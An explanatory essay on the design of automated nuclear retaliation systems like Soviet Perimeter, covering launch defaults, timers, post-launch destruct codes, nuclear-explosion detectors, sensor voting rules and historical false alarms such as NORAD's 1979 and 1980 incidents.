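Under default launch with veto, which Soviet officials rejected for Perimeter, the command post treats the absence of a stop order as a reason to launch. The opposite default requires a positive order, so that silence leaves the missiles where they are. The designs behave alike while the leaders can communicate and differ once they cannot:

| Situation after an alarm | Silence means launch | Silence means no launch |
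|---|---|---|
| No attack, leaders in contact | Leaders can stop the launch | Leaders can withhold the order |
| No attack, leaders alive but cut off | False launch | No launch |
| Real attack, leaders in contact | Leaders choose | Leaders choose |
| Real attack, leaders alive but cut off | Retaliation, whether or not they want it | Failed retaliation |
| Real attack, leaders dead | Retaliation | Failed retaliation |

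The difficult case is when the leaders are alive but cut off, because the command post cannot distinguish this from their death. How often it would guess wrong depends on how likely each is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that during an armed crisis there is a one in a hundred chance that the leaders' links fail for longer than the countdown, and a one in a thousand chance that an attack kills the leaders. A broken link would then be the cause of silence about ten times out of eleven. For the leaders' death to be the cause nine times out of ten, the chance of such a link failure would have to fall to about one in nine thousand. Back-up channels can make such a failure much less likely, but they help less if the same overload or cyberattack disables several of them at once.

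A veto can also fail while the links are working. The leaders have to learn that a countdown is running, conclude that the alarm is false and send a stop order, and the command post has to accept the order as genuine. If each of these four steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 81 per cent of the time, and nearly one false countdown in five would end in a launch. In a design that needs a positive order, an equally reliable chain would lose nearly one genuine launch order in five. The choice of default therefore determines whether failures of equipment and people cause false launches or failed retaliation.

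People who can stop an automated weapon may not do so because they trust it, as an accident in the Iraq war shows. In 2003 an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it but trusted the system, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). National leaders watching a nuclear countdown would have far stronger reasons to doubt the machine, so we can't use this case to estimate how often they would fail to intervene.

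If a state's leaders go silent, the system can transfer the launch decision to an official in a bunker, as *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes Perimeter doing, instead of launching automatically or doing nothing. Leaders who were alive but cut off would still lose control, but the official could decline to launch.

### Timers

Designers can set a time limit for the countdown or for the arming order. A longer countdown gives leaders more time to stop a launch, technicians more time to repair a link, and officers more time to examine the alarm. In the example above, if technicians had time to repair nine in ten of the failed links, silence would be about equally likely to mean that the leaders were dead or that a link was broken. Petrov gave the 1983 alarm the same odds of being real, and he reported it as a malfunction. In a real attack, however, a long countdown also gives the enemy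 more time to destroy the command post, its transmitters or the remaining missiles.

An expiry timer on the arming order returns the system to its dormant state after a fixed period, perhaps 24 hours, unless the leaders renew the order. A forgotten system would therefore switch itself off within a day. The timer doesn't help in a long crisis like the one Katayev described, in which anxious leaders could renew the order every morning for years. After a few weeks, the renewal might become a routine that an aide carries out.

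Expiry can also cause retaliation to fail. Suppose that the leaders renew the order at noon each day and that an attack kills them at 11:50. The system would have ten minutes to recognise the attack before going dormant. The designer could stop the expiry clock whenever the link to the leaders fails, but then a broken cable would also stop the clock and leave the system armed indefinitely. Stopping the clock only when sensors register nuclear explosions avoids this problem, but makes the system depend on the sensors being right.

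The closest thing to an expiry timer in accounts of Perimeter is the automatic shutdown that Yarynich described, which required an open link to the General Staff. The system therefore shut down when there was evidence that someone in command was alive. A plain expiry timer would shut it down if no message came from command, which is safer in a false alarm but worse after a decapitation strike.

### Destroying missiles after launch

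In principle, a launch could still be stopped after the missiles leave their silos. The physicist Sherman Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, proposed that nuclear powers fit their missiles with receivers so that a coded signal could destroy them in flight. No American nuclear-armed missile had such a device, but the technology already existed. A range safety officer can blow up a test missile that goes off course, and after the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, an officer destroyed its boosters by remote control.

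Frankel argued that the superpowers had already accepted an obligation of this sort. Under their 1971 agreement, a country that accidentally launches a nuclear weapon must immediately make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Frankel searched Air Force and contractors' archives and asked former senior officials, but found no sign that the United States had ever formally studied how to do so.

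The proposed system would detect every launch from a country's own territory or ships and report it to a control centre. If the launch was a mistake, people with the authority to launch would order the missile's destruction, and satellites would relay the signal. The decision would probably take longer than the few minutes the missile's engines burn, so Frankel expected most missiles to be destroyed later, in space. By then the target country would have detected them on radar.

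Besides disarming the warhead, the country that had made the mistake would therefore have to convince the other side, before it fired back, that the missile was gone. Frankel wanted the country to send the missile's position and trajectory immediately over a permanent link like the hotline, so that the other side could watch the destruction. He also considered a very small nuclear explosion in space as proof, because a conventional explosion could be faked.

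The military's main objection was that an enemy might use the destruct signal to disarm the country. Strategic Air Command refused to put the test device on its operational missiles because it feared that the Soviet Union might blow them all up in flight, according to the journalist Eric Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*. General Thomas Power, who led the command, warned that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge turn the weapon into a dud.

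Frankel answered the technical part of this objection by calculating the odds of guessing a code. A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy guessing at random would have about a one in 43 million chance of finding the right one. Theft of the codes is the more serious danger. Frankel proposed storing codes in separate places and splitting some of them, so that a spy in one command centre could get only a fraction. He quoted the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy's remark that "the President would want to be told that there is no risk," but conceded that no arrangement could eliminate the risk of espionage.

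His solution was a second signal, the disable code, which would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism. The mechanism would stay active in peacetime and during a crisis. Once leaders had irreversibly decided to launch, they could send the disable code, making stolen destruct codes useless. This largely answers Power's objection, but it also prevents the leaders from using the mechanism if they change their minds.

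Retired submarine commanders complained, more practically, that the device would make the weapons more complicated and less reliable. Frankel found them "extremely uncomfortable" with it. But if forced to choose, they showed some preference for it over electronic locks that would stop them from firing without a code.

Frankel pointed out that if missiles could be recalled, a state that launched on warning could use the remaining flight time, about 20 minutes, to check whether the attack was real. But leaders who believed they could recall their missiles might launch them more readily, or even use them to "play chicken". Frankel replied that forty years of nuclear history hardly suggested such recklessness, but this is weak evidence because no leader in those years had missiles that could be recalled. The other side would also have to watch the missiles approach for much of those 20 minutes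 without launching its own.

For automated retaliation, a destruct signal would help most if the system had launched on a false alarm and the leaders were still in contact, because they would have some extra minutes to correct the mistake. It would help much less if they were cut off, since whatever had blocked their stop order could also block the destruct signal. Frankel assumed that communications would probably be intact during an accidental launch, and his power calculation allowed for 50 separate codes. But a salvo from Perimeter could involve many more missiles, and it would come when the system had already lost contact with the leadership.

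Frankel held that if leaders delegate launch authority, they must also delegate the authority to destroy missiles. Under that rule, an official in a bunker who inherited both powers would be reviewing their own decision with little new information. Frankel suggested that the disable codes could stay at a higher level, so that a control centre could still destroy a missile fired through a misunderstanding below. That would preserve a real check, provided that someone at the higher level was still alive and able to transmit.

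## What changes if launch must wait for confirmed nuclear explosions?

Requiring confirmed nuclear explosions before launch is meant to prevent a mistaken launch, whereas a destruct signal would correct one after the missiles had left. A radar operator can mistake a satellite for a missile, and a faulty computer can report missiles that don't exist, but neither error causes a nuclear explosion. The drawback is that the state can't retaliate until the first warheads have exploded.

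### How sensors recognise a nuclear explosion

The most distinctive sign of a nuclear explosion is a double flash of light. The first pulse lasts about a millisecond, according to *Bomb Alarm System* (2022), an issue of the technology history newsletter Computers Are Bad. The shock wave then blocks most of the light until it has expanded and weakened, and a slower second pulse follows up to a second or so later.

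A nuclear explosion also produces X-rays, a sharp burst of radio energy called an electromagnetic pulse, a shock through the ground, a wave of air pressure, and radioactivity. These signs reach a sensor at very different times. The table gives rough figures for a sensor 18 kilometres (11 miles) from an explosion near the ground.

| Sign | When it arrives | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
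| Double flash | Almost at once, with the second peak up to about a second later | Very little in nature, though faulty equipment can report one |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Almost at once | Lightning and electrical faults produce similar signals |
| X-rays | Never, because air absorbs them within metres. Satellites can detect them from very high explosions | Solar flares |
| Ground shock | After about 3 seconds | Earthquakes, mining blasts, large conventional explosions |
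| Blast pressure | After most of a minute | Large conventional explosions, asteroids bursting in the air |
| Radioactivity | The initial burst fades within a few kilometres. Fallout takes minutes to hours, depending on the wind | Reactor accidents |

The ground shock from a nuclear explosion takes more than a minute to reach a sensor 500 kilometres away, and the sound takes about 25 minutes. A network that must report within seconds therefore has to rely on light or radio signals. A back-up system that acts after the leaders are dead can wait longer, which may be why most accounts of Perimeter mention seismic and pressure sensors as well as light sensors.

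### The Bomb Alarm System

In 1960 a US government planning board called it "essential" to avoid launching missiles on a false warning and asked for a reliable bomb alarm, according to *No Launch on Warning* by Alan Phillips, a physicist who had done radar research for the British Army. The telegraph company Western Union built the alarm, a network of light sensors. It went into service on 1 September 1962 at 98 places in the continental United States and at two radar sites, in Greenland and Alaska, according to *NUDET, Bomb Alarm and B/C Reporting Systems*, a declassified history by NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command.

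Engineers placed three sensors around each likely target, mostly on telephone poles, in a circle with a radius of 11 miles. Each sensor was designed to detect two pulses of light, about as bright as the sun, within roughly a second. Signalling an alarm then took two seconds, short enough to finish before the blast arrived. If a bomb fell off centre and destroyed one sensor, the other two should still have reported. The three sensors were connected to different control centres in case the attack destroyed a control centre too.

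A map at each military headquarters showed red for an explosion, while other lights showed green for a working sensor and yellow for one that was broken or out of contact. Operators could test the whole chain by setting off flash bulbs inside a sensor. Engineers also placed three sensors around a small nuclear test in Nevada, and the alarms appeared promptly at the Pentagon and two Air Force bases.

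The sensors reacted only to a nuclear flash, not to lightning, sunlight or electrical surges, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm*. That may well be true, but faulty circuits between the sensors and the map could still turn a light red. When a power failure blacked out much of the north-eastern United States in November 1965, all the alarms in the area should have turned yellow, but two of them, in different cities, turned red because of circuit errors. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert, although the military apparently did not. This account comes from Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, which relies mainly on Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*.

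The false alarm was believable because nuclear explosions would also have cut the power. One power failure could produce false signs of both explosions and lost communications, which matters for any rule that combines the two, as Perimeter's does. If each of the two red lights came from a single sensor, they would not have counted as explosions under a rule requiring agreement among the three sensors around each city.

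The Air Force also planned a second network that would have used seismic and electromagnetic sensors as well as optical ones. It ordered a prototype with four sites around Washington but asked for further study of the plan to cover the rest of the United States and Canada. By the late 1960s satellites had made the Bomb Alarm System unnecessary.

### Satellites, a disputed flash and asteroids

American detectors are now mainly on GPS satellites, where they detect the flash and X-rays from a nuclear explosion. A satellite can cover a whole country, and a blast on the ground cannot reach it. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes the American nuclear command's 2011 rules for reporting missiles and nuclear explosions. According to the instruction, officers can adjust how readily the system reports an event, but the potential for false reports "can never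 be eliminated". The instruction may have changed since 2011, but the tradeoff it describes applies to any detector.

The best-known ambiguous signal came from an American Vela satellite, which recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa on 22 September 1979. A panel of scientists convened by the White House concluded that it was probably not a nuclear explosion and suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite. Other government analysts thought that a country had secretly tested a bomb. The United States has never publicly settled the question. A rule that allowed launch only after a confirmed nuclear explosion would have required an answer within minutes.

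An exploding asteroid can resemble a nuclear explosion. In October 1990 one exploded above the central Pacific with the energy of more than a kiloton of TNT, and American satellites first registered it as a possible nuclear event. The Defense Department took several months to identify it. Barrett cites an estimate that about eight asteroids a year explode with at least one kiloton of energy, and about one a year with at least 20 kilotons, more than the Hiroshima bomb.

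Those figures are for the whole planet. Russia covers about 3.4 per cent of the Earth's surface, so if the explosions are evenly spread, one of at least a kiloton should occur above Russia about every four years. For the area within 100 kilometres of Moscow, the interval is about 2,000 years. Unlike the false triggers discussed in the previous section, asteroid explosions don't become more common during political crises. If Russia armed a system for 10 days a year, an asteroid explosion of at least a kiloton would occur above the country during an armed period only about once in 136 years.

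Most of these explosions happen too high up to shake the ground much, so seismic sensors would help rule them out. One exception was the asteroid that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, which released several hundred kilotons and broke windows across the city.

### The case for waiting

People can usually identify a false missile warning by waiting to see whether an explosion follows. On the morning of 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. The confused operators reported that a missile would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. No explosion followed, and the operators then reported the cause of the false alarm. That afternoon, a new radar station in Texas mistook another satellite for two missiles. Phillips writes that this warning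 was given little credence because no impact had been reported by the time it reached NORAD's commander.

A state that launches on warning gives up the check that a confirmed explosion provides. American officials have often preferred the term "launch under attack", which the Pentagon's dictionary defined as a launch "prior to first impact", although the term suggests waiting for an explosion. Barrett uses it for a posture that requires more evidence than launch on warning, from more independent sensors. That should reduce false alarms, but the state still launches before any explosion.

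In 1959 the White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner said that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would give the United States time to fire its missiles before they were destroyed, according to the National Security Archive. Ten years later, White House officials objected that half the warnings from one type of radar were false. A National Security Council staff member replied that the new satellites would probably produce only one false alarm a year. Phillips takes this to mean that the staff member found that rate acceptable. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama criticised the readiness to launch quickly, but neither changed it as president, the National Security Archive (2019) notes.

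Phillips and Starr (2006), in *Change "Launch on Warning" Policy*, proposed that the United States and Russia adopt a policy they called "Retaliatory Launch Only After Detonation". Combined with Phillips's longer paper, the procedure would work like this in the United States:

1. When officers judge that a warning might be real, they contact the president and tell the launch crews to prepare.
2. While the missiles are thought to be in flight, the president decides whether to retaliate if the attack turns out to be real, and gives a conditional order.
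3. The crews carry out every step except the last. They might receive only half of the launch code at this stage.
4. If detectors report a nuclear explosion at the predicted time, the crews launch without another order from the president. If no explosion comes, they return to peacetime readiness.

Phillips and Starr also wanted the detectors to signal the missile silos directly, as well as the command centres, so that destroying the command centres would not prevent retaliation.

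This is partial automation, though the proposal doesn't describe it that way. The president decides before knowing whether the attack is real, much as a Soviet leader would have done by authorising retaliation in advance. A detector then determines whether it is real. The crews still turn the keys, but they have no information to check the signal against.

Waiting for confirmed explosions makes war from a false warning much less likely than launch on warning does. Phillips and Starr argue that the risk would fall to zero if both sides adopted the policy, but a false report of an explosion could still coincide with a false warning. Suppose that the detectors produce one false report a year at a random moment, and that crews would accept any report within a five-minute period around the predicted impact. The chance that a given false warning coincides with a false report of an explosion is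 then 5 minutes out of the 525,600 in a year, or about one in 105,000.

The calculation assumes that the two errors have separate causes. On 9 November 1979 NORAD reported a large Soviet missile attack because an exercise tape was running on the warning computers. The simulated attack appeared at four command centres. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that it was a false alarm. A more complete exercise might have simulated the explosions too. Sending detector signals to the silos by a separate route would protect against this failure.

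Either country could adopt the policy alone by changing its orders. Phillips and Starr estimate that this would roughly halve the risk, which is right only if both sides are equally likely to act on a false warning. Otherwise, the policy would reduce the risk more if the side with the less reliable or more automatic warning system adopted it. In *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, Ryabikhin (2019) writes that Russia's system moves from one threat level to the next automatically. The designers had planned a channel for an operator to view and judge the satellite picture, but they removed it, arguing that experts had written the algorithm and that operators were less well trained and more emotional. An operator can still argue that a warning is mistaken, but the reduced role for human judgment at that stage strengthens the case for requiring a confirmed explosion before launch.

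Podvig reports that Soviet planners rejected launch on warning, so the Soviet Union may already have intended to wait for confirmed explosions. But *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, in the 2001 book that Podvig edited, calls launch on warning the main option in Soviet doctrine. Perhaps Soviet forces could launch on warning but their commanders did not plan to rely on it, though this explanation appears in neither source.

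### What waiting costs

The most obvious drawback of waiting is that the enemy can destroy missiles before they launch. Phillips expected that American missiles could launch within a minute of the first explosion. An attacker would therefore have to destroy nearly all of them within that minute, using warheads fired from widely scattered silos at widely scattered targets. Phillips and Starr counted more than 2,000 warheads ready to launch on each side in 2006, and judged that fewer than 5 per cent of them (about 100) could do unacceptable damage to the attacker.

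The longer crews take to launch after the first explosion, the more missiles the state loses. Suppose that an attack on 400 silos is spread evenly over ten minutes and that every warhead destroys its silo. The state loses 40 missiles if crews launch one minute after the first explosion, and 200 if they take five minutes. A state that waits for confirmed explosions therefore has a reason to automate the steps that follow, so this cautious rule may reduce human involvement in those steps.

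Simulations based on public data suggest that 100 to 200 of the United States' roughly 400 land-based missiles would survive if it did not launch until the attack was over, according to War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*. That article defends launching before impact and argues that the researchers behind the simulations misjudge how a change would affect deterrence. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* takes the other side, citing an analysis that found the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target after a Russian strike than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty and no longer worth hitting.

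These figures apply to a country with hundreds of silos, and the United States also has submarines at sea. A state whose only nuclear weapons are 20 land-based missiles could lose all of them in an attack that would leave the United States with 100 missiles.

The state may also lose its communications while it waits. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* predicts that the command system would be among the first targets and that its destruction could hamper even a launch on warning. Phillips, whose comments are the basis for the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons' *Questions and Answers About No Launch on Warning*, concedes there that nuclear explosions high above the atmosphere might damage satellites and communications, and calls this a possible "weak point in my position". He still doubted that such an attack could stop the missiles from launching, and noted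 that seawater protects submarines from the electromagnetic pulse. A high-altitude opening attack would not satisfy a rule that counts only explosions near the ground.

Finally, the attack may destroy the sensors that report it. The Bomb Alarm System's designers kept the sensors 11 miles from the target for this reason, but the reports travelled over commercial telephone and telegraph lines, which an attack could cut. The designer of an automatic system has to decide how it should respond when a sensor goes silent. An enemy can prevent retaliation by destroying the network if the system treats silence as no explosion, but if it treats silence as evidence of an explosion, a blackout like the one in 1965 looks like an attack on a whole region. The Bomb Alarm System showed a yellow light for a silent sensor, and the people watching the map had to judge whether there had been an explosion.

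### How many explosions, where and how large?

Phillips and Starr would accept a single explosion as confirmation, but only if it occurred during an attack the warning system had predicted, and at the predicted time. A system that works without a missile warning, such as Perimeter, has to rely more on the explosions as evidence of an attack. No public source gives the number of explosions that Perimeter's detectors must register.

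| Requirement | False launches it helps to prevent | Attacks it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Several explosions | Retaliation for one accident, one terrorist bomb or one asteroid | A decapitation strike with one or two warheads |
| Explosions near command posts | Retaliation for most asteroids and for accidents at remote bases | An attack that begins with missile fields or submarine ports |
| Explosions above a minimum size | Retaliation for most asteroids | An attack with small warheads |
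| Explosions at a predicted time | Retaliation for almost any isolated explosion | An attack that the warning system did not detect |

Each requirement has a drawback. Raising the minimum size from one kiloton to 20 would reduce the number of qualifying asteroid explosions from about eight a year to one. But Barrett points out that weapons designed to produce an especially strong electromagnetic pulse have low yields, so the higher minimum could exclude a weapon well suited to cutting off the leadership from its forces.

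Requiring several explosions is a good safeguard against launching in response to an accident, since two unrelated nuclear accidents on the same day are hardly conceivable. But it could block retaliation after a decapitation strike, which might take only one warhead on the capital. The designer could require only one explosion near the capital and several elsewhere, but the capital is also where a terrorist would be most likely to set off a bomb.

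Five explosions within ten minutes suggest an attack, but without a time limit, a system that stays armed for months could add up isolated false reports until it reached five. A short limit prevents this, but it could also make the system miss a slow attack in which an enemy fires one missile at a time.

### What an explosion does not reveal

A detector can establish that a nuclear weapon exploded, and roughly where and how powerfully, but even a perfect one cannot identify the attacker, because the flash looks much the same whoever built the bomb. Laboratories can learn something about a weapon's origin from its debris, but this takes far longer than a launch decision allows. A missile track is more helpful because it leads back to a launch site. In Phillips and Starr's proposed procedure, the warning therefore suggests who is attacking, and the explosion confirms that the attack is real.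 A missile fired from a submarine is harder to attribute, since several countries may have submarines in the same ocean, and a bomb delivered by lorry leaves no track.

Barrett describes how this could go wrong with Perimeter. He imagines terrorists exploding a nuclear weapon near Washington and another near Moscow two minutes later. The second explosion triggers the detectors and cuts the links between the bunker and headquarters. The official in the bunker has felt the blast and can see that every condition for retaliation has been met, but does not know about the Washington explosion, which would make an American attack seem much less likely. Barrett also considers an attack on Russia by a third country, such as China, which would probably combine nuclear explosions with attacks on communications. Perimeter's conditions are based on these same signs, so its missiles might then be launched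 at the United States.

A nuclear explosion could also be an accident. On 21 January 1968 an American B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire and crashed on the ice seven miles from the radar base at Thule in Greenland. The conventional explosives in the weapons went off without causing a nuclear explosion, but the weapons' design at the time could not guarantee that outcome. Phillips explains that NORAD was linked to the base by direct radio, a bomb alarm, and radio relayed by the same B-52. A nuclear explosion would have turned the alarm red and cut the other two links, just as a Soviet attack would have. (The Air Force museum's dates suggest that the alarm network had closed by then, but any detector would have the same problem.) The President had approved a map of bomber routes that showed no flight near Thule, so officers would have had little reason to suspect an accident. A rule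 requiring several explosions would have prevented an automatic response.

It is also hard to tell from one explosion what will come next. The explosion could be the first of a thousand or a single strike meant as a warning. The American instruction that Hayes describes requires officers to assess every nuclear explosion separately, even if they have already judged earlier ones to be part of an attack. A rule that launches automatically after five explosions includes no such assessment, so it would respond the same way to five terrorist bombs, five small warheads at sea bases and the opening of an all-out attack.

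## How much protection does voting among sensors give?

A rule that counts explosions still depends on the sensors that report them. A designer can require several sensors to agree so that one faulty sensor can't cause a false launch. Under a k-of-n voting rule, the system treats an attack as detected only when at least *k* of its *n* sensors report it. Engineers use similar rules to shut down nuclear reactors, but they can accept more false alarms because an unnecessary shutdown only costs money. In a retaliation system, both kinds of error are serious, since a false alarm could launch nuclear weapons when there has been no attack and a missed detection could prevent retaliation after a real one.

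### Counting the votes

Let *p* be the chance that a sensor reports an attack during some period when there is none, and *q* the chance that it misses an attack that does take place. If all the sensors are equally good and err independently, the binomial formulas give the chance that the group errs:

- False alarm = the sum of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n
- Miss = the sum of C(n, j) × (1 − q)ʲ × qⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to k − 1

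C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick *j* sensors out of *n*. The first formula adds up the chances that exactly *k* sensors raise a false alarm, that exactly *k* + 1 do, and so on up to all *n*. The second adds up the chances of each case in which too few sensors report a real attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that three sensors watch for an attack. On any given day each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and, if an attack comes, a 10 per cent chance of missing it. Two sensors can raise a false alarm together in three ways, each with a chance of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, and all three can do so with a chance of 0.01³. Under a two-of-three rule, that makes 0.0298 per cent. The other rules work out as follows:

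| Rule | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| One-of-three | 2.97% | 0.1% |
| Two-of-three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| Three-of-three | 0.0001% | 27.1% |
| Three-of-five | 0.001% | 0.9% |

Two-of-three voting looks like a good compromise, since it gives fewer false alarms and misses fewer real attacks than a single sensor. Three-of-three voting almost eliminates false alarms but misses more than a quarter of real attacks, because any one sensor can block the alarm. A state that can afford five sensors does better than two-of-three on both counts.

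The length of the period within which alarms count as agreement also matters. In this example, two false alarms on the same day count as agreement even if they are hours apart. If the sensors had to report within the same ten minutes, and each false alarm was brief, the two-of-three figure would fall from 0.03 per cent a day to about 0.0002 per cent a day.

### Sensors that err together

All these figures assume that the sensors err independently, but sensors that share a power supply or a piece of software may not. A common-cause failure is a single fault or event that makes several supposedly independent sensors or channels err together.

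Suppose that 5 per cent of each sensor's false alarms, a fraction reliability engineers call the beta factor, come from a cause that affects all three. This shared cause occurs on 0.05 per cent of days and makes every sensor report an attack. Independent false alarms still add about 0.03 per cent under a two-of-three rule, so the system's total false alarm rate rises to about 0.08 per cent of days.

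No voting rule can reduce the chance of a false alarm below 0.05 per cent. The chance rises most under three-of-three, by about 500-fold. Extra sensors don't lower this minimum if the same cause affects them too. The ten-minute limit doesn't lower it either, because a shared cause tends to make the sensors err at the same moment.

Sensors can also miss an attack together. If 5 per cent of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, a one-of-three rule misses about 0.6 per cent of attacks instead of 0.1 per cent.

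### How likely is it that an alarm is real?

A low false-alarm rate does not mean that most alarms are real, because real attacks may be rarer still. Bayes' rule combines the two. If *a* is the chance of an attack before any alarm, *d* the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* its chance of a false alarm, then:

- Chance that an alarm is real = (a × d) ÷ (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 1,000. In a million such days there would be 1,000 attacks, and a two-of-three rule would detect 972 of them. If the sensors were independent, the rule would also raise 298 false alarms on the other 999,000 days, so about 77 per cent of its 1,270 alarms would be real. If the sensors had the shared cause of error, there would be 768 false alarms, and about 56 per cent of all alarms would be real.

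| Rule | Alarm is real, independent sensors | Alarm is real, with shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One-of-three | 3% | 3% |
| Two-of-three | 77% | 56% |
| Three-of-three | 99.9% | 59% |
| Three-of-five | 99% | 66% |

When only one in twenty of each sensor's false alarms has a shared cause, requiring all three sensors to agree prevents hardly any more false alarms than requiring two of three, and it misses almost ten times as many attacks. A designer who assumed the sensors were independent would overrate the three-of-three rule and think its alarms almost certain to be right.

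The result depends just as much on the chance of an attack. A chance of one in 1,000 a day, sustained for a year, would mean about a three in ten chance of nuclear war, so that figure describes a grave crisis. If the chance were one in 1,000 a year, about one in 110 two-of-three alarms would be real with independent sensors, and about one in 290 with the shared cause. A fixed voting rule ignores this difference. An arming order accounts for it crudely, by making the count matter only when leaders already think an attack is likely.

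### Why satellites and radars must agree

The best defence against common-cause failure is to use sensors that work on different physical principles, as the American system does by checking its heat-sensing satellites against its radars. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this cross-check a fundamental feature of the design. An American alert still requires at least two different and independent sensor systems to detect the threat, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*.

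Radars and infrared satellites make different mistakes. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive, but the moon does not look like a rocket engine to an infrared satellite. Sunlight reflected from clouds triggered a false alarm from Soviet satellites in 1983, but it would not show up as a missile on radar.

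Waiting for both satellites and radar to detect an attack takes time. Satellites should detect a launch almost at once, but according to Hart and Goldwater, the northern radars would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later, in a flight of about 30 minutes. Missiles from submarines can arrive sooner and destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so a system may lose its radar while waiting for it to confirm the attack.

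Agreement between the sensors also establishes only that there is a missile. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. One seemed at first to be on a path that could end in the United States, and American commanders held a conference to assess the threat. The missiles were real, so a vote among sensors would have correctly confirmed that they existed without establishing whether they were an attack. Barrett raises a similar worry that long-range American missiles with conventional warheads could look like a nuclear attack to both Russian satellites and Russian radars.

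### Alarms that began after the sensors

Satellites and radars cannot correct a fault in the computers that collect their reports. The two best-known American false alarms of the period began in such computers.

According to the National Security Archive, the false alarm of 9 November 1979 occurred when software simulating a Soviet attack, which was being used to test NORAD's computers, somehow passed into the live warning display. Newspapers had given a simpler explanation, that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

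Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a report to President Carter, which Brzezinski's military aide William Odom passed on in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and showed none. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, who received some of the sensor data directly, noticed the contradiction within a minute, and a conference dismissed the alarm in under six minutes. Brown told Carter that the episode was reassuring on the whole.

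The National Security Archive has also published a less reassuring account, in which NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an "attack was underway". The two versions are hard to reconcile. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had good information, but he was also defending his own department.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a routine test of the communication lines. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts so that the posts could tell whether their links were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

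At about 2:26 a.m., Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. A declassified chronology from the National Security Archive records that the Pentagon's display later showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed.

According to Hart and Goldwater, officers decided within minutes that the data were false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. On 6 June, engineers ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings came back. Even so, Brown told Carter that the suspected 46-cent chip had not failed again when tested.

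In both cases the sensors' votes were correct, and the error arose where a computer counted or passed on the result. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor would not prevent such an error. A second route for the data did help. The satellites and one type of radar sent their reports directly to all four main command posts, including NORAD. The other sensors, including the northern radars that would have confirmed an attack by intercontinental missiles, reported only to NORAD, so the other posts could check only part of what NORAD told them.

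Hart and Goldwater's figures suggest how much these faults matter. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, about one every four days. Only four alarms went to the next level, a threat assessment conference with more senior officers. Two of the four began with real objects that the sensors had detected, the Soviet training launch and a rocket body falling out of orbit. The faults caused the other two, the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, counts 6 June as a fifth case, which would mean the faults caused three of the five.

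The invented example shows a similar pattern. The shared cause produces only 5 per cent of each sensor's false alarms but about 65 per cent of those that pass a two-of-three vote, because voting filters out most of the independent errors and leaves the shared ones. The record fits the theory well, although four or five cases are too few to estimate a rate and the officers were not applying a formal voting rule.

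NORAD responded by changing the route between sensor and commander. It spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software. It also gave the line-check messages a new format that could not be mistaken for an attack warning and added a display showing its staff what they were sending to others. At Strategic Air Command, the duty officer had previously had orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Under the new orders, the officer was to compare NORAD's data with the direct reports first in most conditions.

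Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because people at every step could recognise the error. Four years after its 1981 report, GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". An automatic system connected to the same displays would have needed a rule for comparing them with direct sensor data, and a designer working before November 1979 might not have thought to include one.

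### How should a dead sensor vote?

A voting rule must also say what happens when a sensor sends nothing. If one of the three sensors in the example has failed, the designer can treat it in several ways:

| Treatment of the dead sensor | What the rule becomes | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| It counts as "no attack" | Both remaining sensors must report | 0.01% | 19% |
| It counts as "attack" | Either remaining sensor is enough | 1.99% | 1% |
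| It drops out, and a majority of working sensors decides | Both remaining sensors must report | 0.01% | 19% |

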